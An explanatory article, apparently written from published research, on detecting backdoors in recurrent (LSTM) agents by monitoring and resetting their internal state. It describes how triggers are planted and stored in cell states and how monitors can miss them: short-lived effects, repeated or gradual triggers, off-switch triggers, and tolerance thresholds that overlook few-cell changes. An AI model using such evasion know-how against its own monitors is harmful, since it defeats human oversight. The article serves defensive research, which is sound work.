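# Monitoring and resetting the internal state of recurrent networks as a defence against backdoors

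## Recurrent networks, backdoors and runtime monitors

A recurrent network is a neural network that processes a sequence one step at a time and carries an internal state from each step to the next. Engineers use these networks where the right response depends on earlier inputs, as in speech, text and the control of robots. A backdoor is behaviour that someone plants in a network during training and that stays dormant until a particular input pattern, the trigger, appears. In a recurrent network, an attacker can use the internal state to store a signal, because the trigger can change the state in a way that persists after the trigger has gone. One possible defence is to monitor the internal state while the network is in use, and to raise an alarm or restore a safe value when the state leaves its normal range.

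Yang, Iyer and colleagues (2019) described the attack that motivates this defence in *Design of Intentional Backdoors in Sequential Models*. In their hypothetical example, an adversary shows the trigger in a single frame of a self-driving car's sensor input, and the car behaves differently from then on, although the trigger never returns. They built a simulated agent in a grid world, which headed for the attacker's destination instead of the user's after a coloured patch had been in view for one step. A filter that inspects each frame has only one chance to catch such an attack, but a monitor can look for the altered internal state throughout the rest of the run.

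### What a recurrent network carries forward

In the general form that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, use, a recurrent network is a function R that takes the current input xₜ and the previous state hₜ₋₁ and returns a new state:

hₜ = R(xₜ, hₜ₋₁)

The starting state h₀ is usually a vector of zeros. Training fixes the weights inside R, so the state is the only part of the network that changes during a run, and anything the network retains about earlier inputs must be stored there. Software for training agents commonly resets the state to h₀ at the start of each run, or episode, as in the procedure described in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?* (Wang, He and Jin, 2026). A trigger stored in the state therefore lasts at most until the end of the episode, but this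 gives little protection when an episode is long, such as a long drive.

Agents need this kind of memory when they observe only part of their surroundings. The simplest theory of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with numerical rewards) assumes that the agent observes the full state of its environment. The next state then depends only on the present state and the agent's action, so the agent doesn't need to remember the past. Noisy sensors and cameras with blind spots violate that assumption. Researchers model these cases as partially observable Markov decision processes, in which the agent receives an observation instead of the environment's true state. The observation depends on the true state, but several states can produce the same observation.

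A small navigation task shows what this requires. The agent starts in a room that contains an object, walks down a corridor, and at the end must turn left or right towards a matching object. It cannot see the first room from the junction, so the same view there can require either turn, depending on the first object. No rule that maps only the current observation to an action can solve the task reliably.

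The ideal memory for such problems is the belief vector, which lists the probability of every possible true state given all the observations and actions so far. Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent needs nothing else from its history to act optimally, and that Bayes' rule computes the new vector from the old one and the latest action and observation. The agent can therefore discard the raw history and keep only the vector. A recurrent network learns some approximation to this vector, but its designers and users may not be able to read it.

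Recurrent networks are still commonly used for this purpose. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025) compared a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the network described below, with a transformer and a state space model as the agent's memory. The GRU did better in every comparison. Wang and his co-authors froze the recurrent part of their network at its random initial weights and trained only the layers around it, and their agents could still recall information over hundreds of steps. This suggests that the ability to store information for a long time comes largely from the architecture, so an attacker does not have to add it.

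### The gates and the two states of an LSTM

The network that Yang and colleagues attacked was a long short-term memory network, or LSTM. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the design in 1997 because simple recurrent networks lose information about the past exponentially fast. An LSTM carries two vectors forward: the cell state c, its long-term store, and the hidden state h, its output at each step. Together they make up its internal state. At step t the network computes:

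- fₜ = σ(Wᶠxₜ + Uᶠhₜ₋₁ + bᶠ), the forget gate
- iₜ = σ(Wⁱxₜ + Uⁱhₜ₋₁ + bⁱ), the input gate
- oₜ = σ(Wᵒxₜ + Uᵒhₜ₋₁ + bᵒ), the output gate
- c̃ₜ = tanh(Wᶜxₜ + Uᶜhₜ₋₁ + bᶜ), the candidate, or new content on offer
- cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ c̃ₜ, the new cell state
- hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ), the new hidden state

Here xₜ is the input at step t. The W matrices hold the learned weights for the current input, the U matrices hold those for the previous hidden state, and each b is a learned constant. The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, while tanh maps it to a value between −1 and 1. The sign ⊙ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry. Each entry belongs to one unit, which has its own gates.

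The forget gate sets how much of the old cell state survives, the input gate sets how much of the candidate enters, and the output gate sets how much of the result appears in h. When a unit's forget gate is near 1 and its input gate is near 0, the unit copies its old value forward almost unchanged. Small differences in the forget gate greatly affect how long the value lasts. With the input gate shut, a forget gate held at 0.99 leaves 37% of a stored value after 100 steps and 5% after 300, while one held at 0.999 leaves 90% and 74%.

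The hidden state has a fixed bound and the cell state does not. Each entry of h is a number between 0 and 1 times a number between −1 and 1, so it always lies between −1 and 1. For c, the equation gives only

|cₜ| ≤ fₜ|cₜ₋₁| + iₜ|c̃ₜ| < |cₜ₋₁| + 1

A unit can therefore add almost 1 to its cell state at every step, so after t steps from zero the state can be anywhere between −t and t. If the forget gate never exceeds some φ below 1, the state stays under 1/(1 − φ), but that limit is still 100 for φ = 0.99 and 1,000 for φ = 0.999.

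Trained LSTMs do use their unbounded cell state to count. Weiss and colleagues trained small LSTMs to recognise strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, and found a unit whose cell state rose with each a and fell with each b. The network was trained on at most 100 of each letter but counted correctly up to 256. A GRU cannot count this way, because its update takes a weighted average of the old state and a candidate between −1 and 1, which keeps the state within those limits.

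An LSTM's hidden state h can obscure what its cell state c contains. If a cell value rises from 5 to 50, tanh(c) changes by less than 0.0001. If the output gate is closed, h is near zero whatever the value of c. A monitor that reads only h could therefore miss a stored trigger until the step when the gate opens and the network's behaviour changes.

### Backdoors that end with the trigger and backdoors that persist

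The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines backdoor poisoning as an attack in training that causes a model to misclassify inputs containing a particular pattern, the trigger. The standard example is a traffic-sign classifier that labels a stop sign as a speed limit when the sign carries a certain sticker. This definition fits classifiers, which return a label. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives a wider definition that is more useful for agents, in which a backdoor, or trojan, makes a network behave in a specific way when it receives a specific trigger. This is the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on these attacks. It also warns that a network that keeps making the same mistake may contain a backdoor or may just be badly trained, and that the two can be hard to tell apart, which is a problem for any detector.

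A backdoor trigger can look like an ordinary part of the environment. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, used a cross-shaped arrangement of lava squares in a maze that normally contains lava. A trigger can also be spread across several observations. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Temporal-Pattern Backdoor Attack to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, defined triggers as relations between successive readings, so inspecting each reading separately does not reveal them. In one example, the first reading exceeds the second by less than 20 and the third exceeds the second by more than 10.

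In most early attacks, the hidden behaviour lasted only while the trigger was in view. For example, a classifier that misreads a stop sign with a sticker on it reads the sign correctly once the sticker is removed. Yu and colleagues call these instant backdoors. To keep one active, the attacker has to keep the trigger in the input, where somebody may notice it. Yang and colleagues built a backdoor that persists after its trigger has gone. They pointed out that the behaviour can also change some time after the trigger appears, at a critical decision. By then the trigger may be long past, which makes it difficult to trace.

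The internal state is worth monitoring because it can preserve the effect of a trigger. If a trigger has left the input and changed nothing in the environment, it can still affect a recurrent network's actions, but only if it altered c or h and some trace of that change remains. A network without an internal state would choose actions as if the trigger had never appeared. TrojAI included a test of this kind, a version of the corridor task with coloured walls. The trigger was a pattern of wall colours that the agent could no longer observe as it approached either object, so a backdoored agent had to store both the object from the first room and whether the pattern had appeared.

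How long a trace can last depends partly on training. *BACKDOORL* (2021), which attacked agents in two-player games, estimated that an LSTM's memory lasts hundreds of steps and decays gradually, so it trained its victim to lose as fast as possible once the trigger had appeared. Yu and colleagues limited the duration to ten steps at most, partly because longer memories take more training and partly because they thought a permanent change would be too conspicuous. An attacker who does the same leaves a monitor much less time to detect anything.

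### What the user knows

The threat model, meaning the assumptions about attacker and defender, is that someone other than the user trained the network. Yang and colleagues consider an attacker who uploads a finished model to a sharing site or sells training as a cloud service. Yu and colleagues consider a user who chooses the architecture and supplies data but hires a third party to train the network. That party can tamper with the data and the rewards, as could a malicious employee in the user's organisation.

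The attacker wants the model to pass the user's tests, so it has to perform well whenever the trigger is absent. Attackers can achieve this, so ordinary performance tests are poor protection against backdoors. In a cloud-computing task where the agent assigned jobs to machines, the backdoored agents of Yu and colleagues averaged 97.8% accuracy on clean data, and the attack succeeded 97.5% of the time.

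The user has the network's architecture and weights, and also the original environment without the attacker's modifications. The user can therefore do any number of clean runs, in which no trigger appears, and record c and h at every step. The user does not know the trigger, or even that one exists. Vyas and colleagues add that the user lacks the resources to retrain the agent. With no examples of a triggered internal state to learn from, the user must describe what is normal and treat departures from it as suspect. Someone who can reach the model only through a remote service, with no access to its internal values, cannot use the defence.

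### Monitors at runtime and checks before deployment

A runtime monitor is a program that runs alongside a deployed network, reads some of its values, and raises an alarm when they look abnormal. The usual alternative is to examine the model before deployment, which NIST calls model inspection. TrojAI concentrated on this approach. Its test teams trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, and the competing teams had to estimate the probability that each model contained one. Some teams looked for statistical oddities in the weights, while others searched for an input that would trigger the hidden behaviour.

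A check before deployment is done once, and if its result is correct, the user never runs a compromised network. But the check has to find the backdoor without the attacker supplying the trigger. A runtime monitor can detect the backdoor when the attacker uses it, so the alarm comes only after the trigger has entered the network, and perhaps after a harmful action. The monitor also leaves the weights unchanged, so the same trigger will work again in the next run. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) therefore treats runtime monitoring as a complement to offline defences that flags a backdoor without removing it. Reese and colleagues likewise recommend continuous monitoring as one safeguard among several.

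Two numbers describe how well a monitor works. The detection rate is the share of triggered cases that raise an alarm, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean cases that do. Neither number means much alone, since a monitor that raises an alarm every time has a perfect detection rate. Lowering the threshold for an alarm generally raises both rates.

Two published monitors show why both the detection rate and the false-positive rate matter. Vyas and colleagues monitored the activations of a maze-navigating agent and detected up to 92% of the episodes that contained a trigger, with 3% false positives. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) reports that a monitor comparing successive layers of a model detected 92.4% of triggered inputs, with 9.93% false positives. The detection rates are almost equal, but the maze monitor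 would raise about 30 false alarms in 1,000 clean episodes, if its 3% is also measured per episode, while the other would raise about 99 in 1,000 clean inputs. Neither monitor tracks a recurrent state over time.

The unit of counting needs the same care, because a case may be a single step, an input or a whole run. A monitor that checks the internal state at every step has many chances to raise a false alarm during a run, so a false-positive rate that seems negligible per step can be intolerable per run.

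Yang and colleagues briefly proposed applying such a monitor to a recurrent network. It would track the internal states of the LSTM's units and, if the values tended towards anomalous ranges, either alert the user or reset the state automatically. They had some reason to think this could work, because they had switched their agent between the two destinations by changing a few of those values by hand. But they did not build or test the monitor, so they reported no detection rate or false-positive rate for it. They left the design of defences to future work, and said that ideally a user would find the backdoor before deploying the network.

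## How a backdoor is stored in an LSTM's internal state

Yang and colleagues based their proposed monitor on how their backdoored agent responded to the trigger. Some of its LSTM units changed value when the trigger appeared and stayed changed after it had gone, which they did not see in a clean agent. The evidence comes from a small simulated world and mostly from two agents, but it is specific enough to show what a monitor would have to detect. Some later backdoors probably change the internal state differently, and a few have effects too brief for this kind of monitor to recognise.

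### The grid-world experiment

The agent starts in the bottom row of a square grid and has to reach a corner of the top row without falling into holes, whose positions change between runs. The user wants it to reach the top right corner, and the attacker wants it to reach the top left. The agent sees only the 3×3 block of squares centred on itself, so for most of a run it can see neither corner. The trigger is a coloured patch that appears in this block for a single step.

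Unlike a clean agent, the backdoored agent must also remember whether the patch has appeared. Yang and colleagues treated this fact as an extra element of the environment's true state. It determines which destination earns a reward, but the agent cannot observe it once the patch has gone. This makes the attack an ordinary memory problem under partial observability, and a user who inspects the network's structure finds a standard LSTM.

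Training mixed two environments. In the normal environment, rewards always followed the user's goal. In the trojan environment, the patch appeared at a random step, and from then on the rewards followed the attacker's goal. The agent received 1 for reaching the correct destination, −1 for falling into a hole or otherwise going wrong, and nothing until the run ended. The training program picked an environment at random for each run, favouring the one in which the agent was doing worse. The agents started on simple grids and moved to harder ones. Backdoored agents took longer to train than clean agents but eventually performed about as well.

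Yang and colleagues compared one backdoored agent and one clean agent more closely. Both had two LSTM layers, of 64 and 32 units, and both trained on 17×17 grids with 30 holes. On such grids, without the trigger, their success rates over 1,000 runs were 94.8% and 93.4%, only 1.4 percentage points apart. The paper labels both figures "backdoor agent", evidently by mistake, so it is unclear which agent did better.

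The differences were larger on some other grids. In the table, success without the trigger means reaching the user's destination, and success with the trigger means reaching the attacker's.

| Grid | Holes | Clean agent, no trigger | Backdoored agent, no trigger | Backdoored agent, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 7 | 92.8% | 94.6% | 54.9% |
| 11×11 | 22 | 85.6% | 93.9% | 70.1% |
| 15×15 | 15 | 98.6% | 95.9% | 97.6% |
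| 19×19 | 19 | 99.5% | 96.2% | 99.4% |
| 23×23 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 23×23 | 23 | 99.4% | 88.5% | 99.3% |
| 27×27 | 27 | 99.8% | 79.5% | 99.6% |

Every run on a given grid without holes is the same, so each figure for the empty 23×23 grid is one result repeated 1,000 times.

The trigger worked poorly on the 7×7 grid with 7 holes, where the agent reached the attacker's destination in only 54.9% of runs. Yang and colleagues suggest that on such a small grid the cell states may not have time to settle at their new values. If no hole is in the way, an agent can cross a 7×7 grid in a dozen moves or fewer, and the patch appears only partway through. A short run therefore also leaves a monitor little time to establish that a shift in the cell states is lasting.

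The backdoored agent had the opposite problem on large grids with few holes. On the 27×27 grid with 27 holes, it reached the user's destination in only 79.5% of runs without the trigger. The backdoor probably switched on by itself in many of the clean runs. Poor navigation is an unlikely explanation, since the agent reached the attacker's destination 99.6% of the time on grids of the same kind after seeing the patch. Yang and colleagues confirmed that the backdoor switched on by itself on the empty 23×23 grid.

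### Three kinds of response to the trigger

To find where the agent stored the trigger, Yang and colleagues ran both agents 350 times in each environment on 27×27 grids with roughly 90 to 100 holes. In the trojan environment the patch always appeared at step 12. They examined the cell state c and the hidden state h of the units, which for 96 units makes 192 values at every step. For each value they compared the average over the runs with the trigger to the average over the runs without it, and they also plotted the standard deviation. They sorted the responses into three types:

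- **Impulse response:** c and h react strongly to the trigger for a short time and then return to their normal range.
- **No response:** c and h do not react noticeably.
- **Step response:** c and h leave their normal range and stay outside it for a long time.

Both agents had units with an impulse response and units with no response. Only the backdoored agent had units with a step response.

The clean agent had not seen the patch in training. Some of its units reacted to the patch for a few steps, but the agent continued to the user's destination. A monitor that raised an alarm at every brief reaction would therefore also flag harmless unfamiliar inputs. A lasting shift is a better sign of a backdoor, because in this experiment it never occurred in the clean agent.

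The LSTM equations allow both kinds of reaction. Suppose the patch opens a unit's input gate and adds some amount to its cell state. If the input gate then closes and the forget gate stays at 0.5, only about 3% of the added amount remains after five steps, which is an impulse response. If the forget gate instead stays very close to 1, the amount remains for the rest of the run, which is a step response. The network can also maintain a value by rewriting it, because the hidden state feeds into the next step's gates and candidate value.

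These results are a limited basis for a monitor. Yang and colleagues gave no numerical rule for how large or how long a deviation must be to count as a step response. They also compared averages over 350 runs, whereas a monitor has only the run in progress. A shift that is obvious in the average can be hard to recognise in one run if the unit's value varies a lot from run to run. They found no step responses in the one clean agent they examined closely, but this is weak evidence about clean agents in other tasks. They expected that a clean agent might need such a response on some grids, for instance to make a long U-turn.

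### Editing the state changes the destination

A step response alone does not show that a unit stores the trigger. After step 12 the triggered agent heads for a different corner, so it passes different squares and takes different actions. A unit that simply tracked the agent's direction or position would also show a lasting difference between the two sets of runs, without having caused the change of destination.

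Yang and colleagues tested this by manually altering the cell states or hidden states of some units with a step response during a run. The agent could still avoid holes, but its destination changed. The edits could send an agent to the attacker's corner without a trigger, or send a triggered agent back to the user's. Yang and colleagues found a similar effect in other backdoored agents.

This is the main evidence that the internal state is the right place to monitor. It shows that the altered values help to cause the malicious behaviour, and that the network stores its destination at least partly apart from its ability to navigate. It also gives some reason to think that a reset could restore the user's goal without disabling the agent. However, the paper does not report the number of units edited, the size of the changes or the success rate, so it is unclear how reliably the method works.

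Yang and colleagues conjectured that an LSTM tends to store long-term information in very few cells. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) found strong support for this in a different setting. They studied a 1,300-unit LSTM trained on Wikipedia text to predict words. In a sentence such as "the boys near the car greet the guy", the network has to remember that the subject is plural until it reaches the verb. The researchers switched off one unit at a time and measured how often the network still preferred the correct form of the verb.

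Only two units had a consistently large effect in the hard cases, where another noun of the opposite number stood between the subject and the verb. Switching off one of them reduced accuracy for plural subjects in sentences like the example from 92.0% to 48.0%, which is about chance. Switching off the other reduced accuracy for singular subjects from 87.2% to 54.2%. The gates worked much as the LSTM equations suggest. At the subject, the forget gate cleared the old value and the input gate let in the new one. The input gate then closed and the forget gate stayed high, so the noun in between did not change the stored value.

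If a backdoor is stored in the same way, its trace may be confined to a few units, and a monitor that only averages over the whole network could miss it. Lakretz and colleagues also found that information needed for only the next few words was spread over many units, and that the latest noun overwrote it. A backdoor with a brief effect might therefore leave a trace spread over more units than one with a lasting effect, but none of these studies measured this.

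The network that Lakretz and colleagues studied was an ordinary LSTM with no known backdoor. So a few units that hold a value for a long time are normal in LSTMs, and finding them with a monitor isn't evidence of tampering.

The same is true of a goal that someone can change by editing the state. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a clean agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The agent's network is an LSTM variant whose cell state has the same layout as the board. They trained simple classifiers to read the agent's planned route from the cell state, then added the directions these classifiers had learned to the cell state to make the agent plan a different route.

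Bush and colleagues tried this on 200 levels where the agent could take a short or a long path and normally took the short one. Edits to the third layer made it solve the level by the long path in 98.8% of cases, compared with 27.8% for edits of similar size in random directions. They repeated part of the edit at every step, which is a stronger intervention than changing a value once. Still, the result means that Yang and colleagues' edits show where their agent stored its destination, but not that only backdoored agents have a destination that can be edited.

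### Backdoors that switch on or off without the trigger

On the empty 23×23 grid, the backdoored agent went to the attacker's corner although no patch appeared. Yang and colleagues call the cause an unintentional trigger, meaning a sequence of ordinary observations that activates the backdoor. They traced the behaviour to the units with a step response, which left their normal range between about steps 23 and 30. From then on, the agent behaved as if it had seen the patch.

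They also recorded the reverse in one run with the trigger, where a unit that had been storing the attacker's goal suddenly dropped in value at step 20 and the agent failed to reach the attacker's destination. They suspect a sudden change in the gates in both cases, such as an input gate opening wide or a forget gate falling. A forget gate of 0.1 removes 90% of a stored value in one step.

Most of these accidents happened in environments quite unlike the training grids, which had holes in about 10% of their squares. Without the trigger, the agent's success rate fell to 88.5% and 79.5% on the two large grids with holes in only about 4% of their squares, so long stretches of empty squares may be part of the cause. Size seems to matter too, because the agent had no trouble on an empty 19×19 grid.

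Unintentional activation complicates the counting of errors. The backdoor is active and the agent is heading to the wrong place even though the run contains no trigger, so an alarm would be correct. An evaluation that labels runs only by whether the trigger appeared would count that alarm as a false positive.

A backdoor that switches on without its trigger could also distort the monitor's reference range. The user builds that range from clean runs of a network that may already contain a backdoor. If the backdoor switches on during some of those runs, the range will include the shifted values, and the monitor will not flag them when a real trigger appears. The user can reduce this risk by leaving out runs in which the agent failed, though this also excludes some unusual but legitimate states.

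A user who tests the agent in unfamiliar environments may discover the backdoor before deployment, because an agent that navigates well but repeatedly goes to the same wrong corner is suspicious. Yang and colleagues point out that the attacker can make these accidental activations rarer, but the backdoor will then probably sometimes fail to respond to the real trigger. They think an attacker may well accept that trade-off, so a user shouldn't count on finding a careful attacker's backdoor by chance.

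A deliberate search is more likely to find inputs that activate a backdoor. *PolicyCleanse* (2022) describes a search for action sequences that make a backdoored agent fail, applied to the game-playing agents of *BACKDOORL*. Within 2,000 iterations, the search succeeded in at least 11.6% of attempts against four-legged agents and 36.6% against humanoid ones, and it found nothing for clean agents. The backdoored agents deteriorated after these sequences, as they did after the attacker's own. A backdoor can thus respond to more inputs than its designer chose. This is a reason to monitor the internal state rather than filter inputs for one known trigger, provided that the different inputs shift the state in a similar way.

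### Backdoors designed to end after a few steps

The patch in the grid world changed the agent's goal for the rest of the run, whereas the backdoors that Yu and colleagues built into their cloud job scheduler stop by themselves. Each trigger was a pattern across four to six successive readings, and its effect was meant to last three to seven steps, depending on the trigger. During training, Yu and colleagues reversed the rewards for that many steps after the last reading of the pattern.

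The network, which had two LSTM layers, learned to stop at about the right time. Yu and colleagues measured how closely the actual duration matched the intended one, and average agreement was between 93% and 100% for all four triggers at five workloads. Afterwards the scheduler's performance quickly returned to normal.

They did not report what happened in the internal state, but the task requires the network to retain enough of the earlier readings to recognise the complete pattern, and then to run something equivalent to a countdown. Weiss and colleagues showed that LSTMs can count in their cell state, so a unit's value might rise or fall for a few steps and then return to its usual level. This would resemble what Yang and colleagues call an impulse response, which clean agents also show. Each reading in the pattern can look ordinary by itself, so perhaps no single reading would cause an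 obvious disturbance.

A monitor that raises an alarm only after ten consecutive abnormal steps would miss all four of these backdoors. One that requires five could detect the effects that last six or seven steps, but only after five harmful decisions, and it would miss those that last three or four. Requiring fewer steps would detect more of the backdoors but also raise more false alarms from brief disturbances in clean runs.

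Yu and colleagues found that longer effects did more damage, and in one test they extended the duration to 42 steps. An attacker who keeps the effect short can make up for the reduced damage by repeating the trigger, and Yu and colleagues' test data contained four activations within 100 steps. A monitor might notice the repetition if it kept a record of brief excursions over the whole run, but would not if it cleared that record after each return to normal.

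*BLAST* (Fang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used an intermediate duration, limiting the effect to 20 or 40 steps in game-playing agents with GRUs. A standard test that clusters a network's activations failed to separate the triggered cases from the clean ones. Yang and colleagues had already raised the possibility of a second trigger that returns the agent to normal. The attacker could use it to end the shift at any time, perhaps before a slow monitor had reacted.

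### Triggers made of actions

In *BACKDOORL*, the trigger is something an opponent does in a two-player game. In the main tests, the opponent stood still for a while. The attackers generated training examples with a program that kept an explicit flag for whether the trigger had occurred, but they left the flag out of the examples. The LSTM trained on them had to infer the flag from its observations and store it. The flag is the same kind of hidden fact as in the grid world, but the evidence for it arrives over many steps.

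The victim won less often when the trigger was longer. In a race between four-legged agents, it won 49.9% of games with no trigger, 40.9% when the opponent stood still for 5 steps, 16.5% for 30 steps and 5.0% for 100 steps. One possible reason is that the internal state moves further from normal as evidence of the trigger accumulates. Another is that the network learns a longer trigger more easily. If the state does move gradually, a monitor would have to detect a slow drift rather than a sudden jump.

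The monitor also has to detect the stored trigger before the victim visibly starts to fail. In a sample of 500 games, most ended after 60 to 70 steps. Once the victim starts to fall over, its internal state is likely to be abnormal for that reason alone, so an alarm at that point would be easy to raise but of little use.

Some triggers of this type may not need the network's memory. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) follows *BACKDOORL* in training one network to imitate a mixture of winning and fast-failing play, but defines the backdoor by dividing the environment's states into normal and triggered ones. The current state therefore includes whether the trigger has occurred, so the policy does not depend explicitly on the past. If the agent can also observe that information at every step, it does not need to store it, and the trigger itself need not cause any lasting shift in c and h.

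The lava maze backdoor in *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers* (Ashcraft and Karra, 2021) needs no memory. Its trigger is a cross or T shape of lava squares that the agent sees in a single observation, and the network had no recurrent part. Yu and colleagues incorrectly describe the trigger as a sequence of actions. The agent walked into the lava in 94 of 100 test runs with the trigger. Such a network has no recurrent state to monitor, so the user would need a different defence.

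### Stored effects that fade

More recent work has found persistent backdoors in larger recurrent agents. *TrojanWorld* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) attacked world-model agents, which learn to predict how their surroundings will change and use those predictions to choose actions. The trigger was a magenta sphere that stayed in the camera's view for 16% of an episode. Huang, Liang and colleagues measured how closely the agent's actions then matched the direction of the attacker's chosen action, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

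After the sphere disappeared, one recurrent agent's average match over the rest of the episode was 1.00 and 0.95 on two tasks. On two others, the match faded gradually and averaged 0.73 and 0.70. Huang and colleagues think the recurrent state carries the attacker's preference forward and each new clean observation can weaken it a little. Their plots of the state support this, but they caution that the plots do not prove the state has settled into a stable region.

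For comparison, another agent chose its actions from a short window of recent observations. On one task, its performance fell by only about 18% when the sphere appeared briefly, but by 99.8% when the sphere stayed in view throughout. The backdoor worked in this agent, but its effect largely ended when the trigger left the window. This supports the assumption behind the monitor that an effect which outlasts its trigger depends on information the agent carries forward.

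Persistence also depended on how Huang and colleagues trained the backdoor. When they left out training on the steps after the sphere's removal, the backdoor on one task still worked while the sphere was visible, but afterwards the agent's actions were almost as far from the attacker's choice as a clean agent's. When they included up to eight of these steps, the effect on the same task lasted for the rest of the episode, about 170 steps. The number of steps covered in training therefore does not reliably predict how long the effect will last.

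A fading effect is harder to monitor than the step response in the grid world. The internal state probably deviates most soon after the trigger, and it may return to the reference range while the agent's actions still favour the attacker's goal. A monitor that raises an alarm only after a long unbroken deviation could then miss the effect, and one that cancels its alarm once the state returns to the reference range could do so too early.

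## How a monitor decides that an internal state is out of range

Yang and colleagues did not say how a monitor should tell an anomalous range from a normal one. Other researchers have developed several methods for this, mostly to detect unfamiliar inputs to classifiers, and a user could adapt them to an LSTM. The methods define normality differently, so each misses different backdoors.

### From clean runs to an alarm

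A monitor of this kind works in five steps:

1. The user runs the network many times without a trigger and records c and h at every step.
2. A program turns the recordings into a reference, which describes the values that count as normal.
3. When the network is in use, the monitor reads each new internal state and calculates a score for how far it departs from the reference.
4. The monitor compares the score with a threshold.
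5. If the score exceeds the threshold, for several steps in a row if the rule requires that, the monitor raises an alarm.

In the formulas below, s(t) is the list of all values of c and h at step t, and sⱼ(t) is its j-th value. For Yang and colleagues' agent, the list has 192 entries.

The user needs two separate sets of clean runs, one to build the reference and another to set the threshold. Some references perfectly fit the runs used to build them, so the monitor would raise no false alarms on those runs even if it raised them on other clean runs.

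The user also has to decide whether to set one range for all the steps of a run or a separate range for each step. Suppose a cell's value rises by 1 at each step and reaches 50 by the end. The pooled range is 0 to 50, so a value of 40 at step 12 looks normal. A separate range for step 12 would flag it. But separate ranges need more clean runs, and they work poorly when the same event can happen early in one run and late in another.

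### Minimum and maximum values

The simplest reference is the smallest and largest value that each unit took in the clean runs. Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, states the rule in this form:

Lⱼ = the minimum of sⱼ over all recorded steps

Uⱼ = the maximum of sⱼ over all recorded steps

Raise an alarm if sⱼ(t) < Lⱼ or sⱼ(t) > Uⱼ for any j.

The check takes very little computation, at most 384 comparisons per step for 192 values. It can also catch a backdoor that uses a single cell, because one value outside its interval is enough to raise an alarm.

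One weakness of this rule is that a single outlier in the clean runs permanently sets the limit. Recording more clean runs can only widen the intervals, which reduces false alarms but may also hide a trigger. The problem is worse for the hidden state h than for the cell state c. If a unit's h already swings between −0.99 and 0.99 in clean runs, it can barely leave that interval, because h always stays between −1 and 1. A monitor that uses this rule therefore needs to read c as well.

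The rule also does not check combinations of values. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) gives an example with five recorded pairs of values. In the first three pairs, the first value is at most 0.2 and the second is at least 0.5. In the last two, the first value is at least 0.6 and the second is at most 0.3. Overall, the first value ranges from 0.1 to 1.0 and the second from 0.2 to 1.0. The pair (0.9, 0.9) therefore passes both tests, although no recorded pair has both values above 0.3.

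Grouping the recordings first removes much of this empty space. In the example, the first three pairs form one group and the last two another. If each group has its own pair of intervals, the two small rectangles touch only 7 of the 25 cells in a 5×5 grid laid over the original rectangle, and (0.9, 0.9) falls outside both. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, used this method to detect kinds of images that a classifier had not been trained on. They sorted the recordings by the class the network predicted, divided each class into groups, and drew a box around each group. They found that grouping could improve precision substantially.

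An agent has no classes of this kind, but the user could sort its recordings by the action it chose or by the stage of the run. Wu and his co-authors also built a second set of boxes from inputs that the network got wrong. Their monitor accepts a state that lies only in the boxes for correct results, marks it as uncertain if it lies in both sets, and otherwise rejects it. A second set might help with backdoors that switch on by themselves, because the failed runs would contain examples of the altered state. The user could keep these examples as a reference for suspect states instead of discarding them.

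False alarms are the main practical difficulty. Cheng used monitors on a network that steered by camera images on a small laboratory track, and found that slight changes in lighting could set the monitors off. He considered a false-positive rate of 1% too high for autonomous driving. To reduce false alarms, he replaced each recorded value with the interval of values that the neuron could take if the input changed slightly. This cut the false-positive rate from 0.62% to 0.125%, and the monitor still detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before.

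That network had no recurrent state. In an LSTM, a small change in the input alters the state, and each altered state alters the next. The calculated intervals would probably widen with every step, and over a long run they might become too wide to be useful.

### Patterns of high and low values

Another kind of reference records combinations of neuron values directly but keeps less detail about each value. The program sets a cut-off for each neuron, writes 1 if the value is above it and 0 if not, and stores every pattern of ones and zeros that occurs in normal use. The monitor raises an alarm when a new pattern differs from all the stored ones.

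Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, tested this on image classifiers and measured how much tolerance the comparison needs. Their tolerance was the number of neurons in which a new pattern could differ from a stored one without causing an alarm. The results for a network that reads handwritten digits were:

| Neurons allowed to differ | Images that raised an alarm | Share of those images that the network misread |
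|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% |

With more tolerance, each alarm was more likely to indicate a real mistake, but the monitor also missed more mistakes. The network misread 1.19% of the images. Judging from the figures in the table, the monitor flagged about 69% of these mistakes with no tolerance, 37% with a tolerance of one neuron and 16% with a tolerance of two.

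This trade-off makes it hard to detect a backdoor stored in a few cells. If the trigger changes only two entries in the pattern, a monitor with a tolerance of two misses it. A cut-off also discards the size of a change. If a cell's value normally lies between 1 and 3 and jumps to 40, it is above a cut-off of 0 both before and after, so its entry in the pattern stays the same. Cheng's 2020 paper reduces this problem by dividing each neuron's values into four intervals instead of two, but this creates many more possible patterns.

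### Quantile ranges and a count of unusual values

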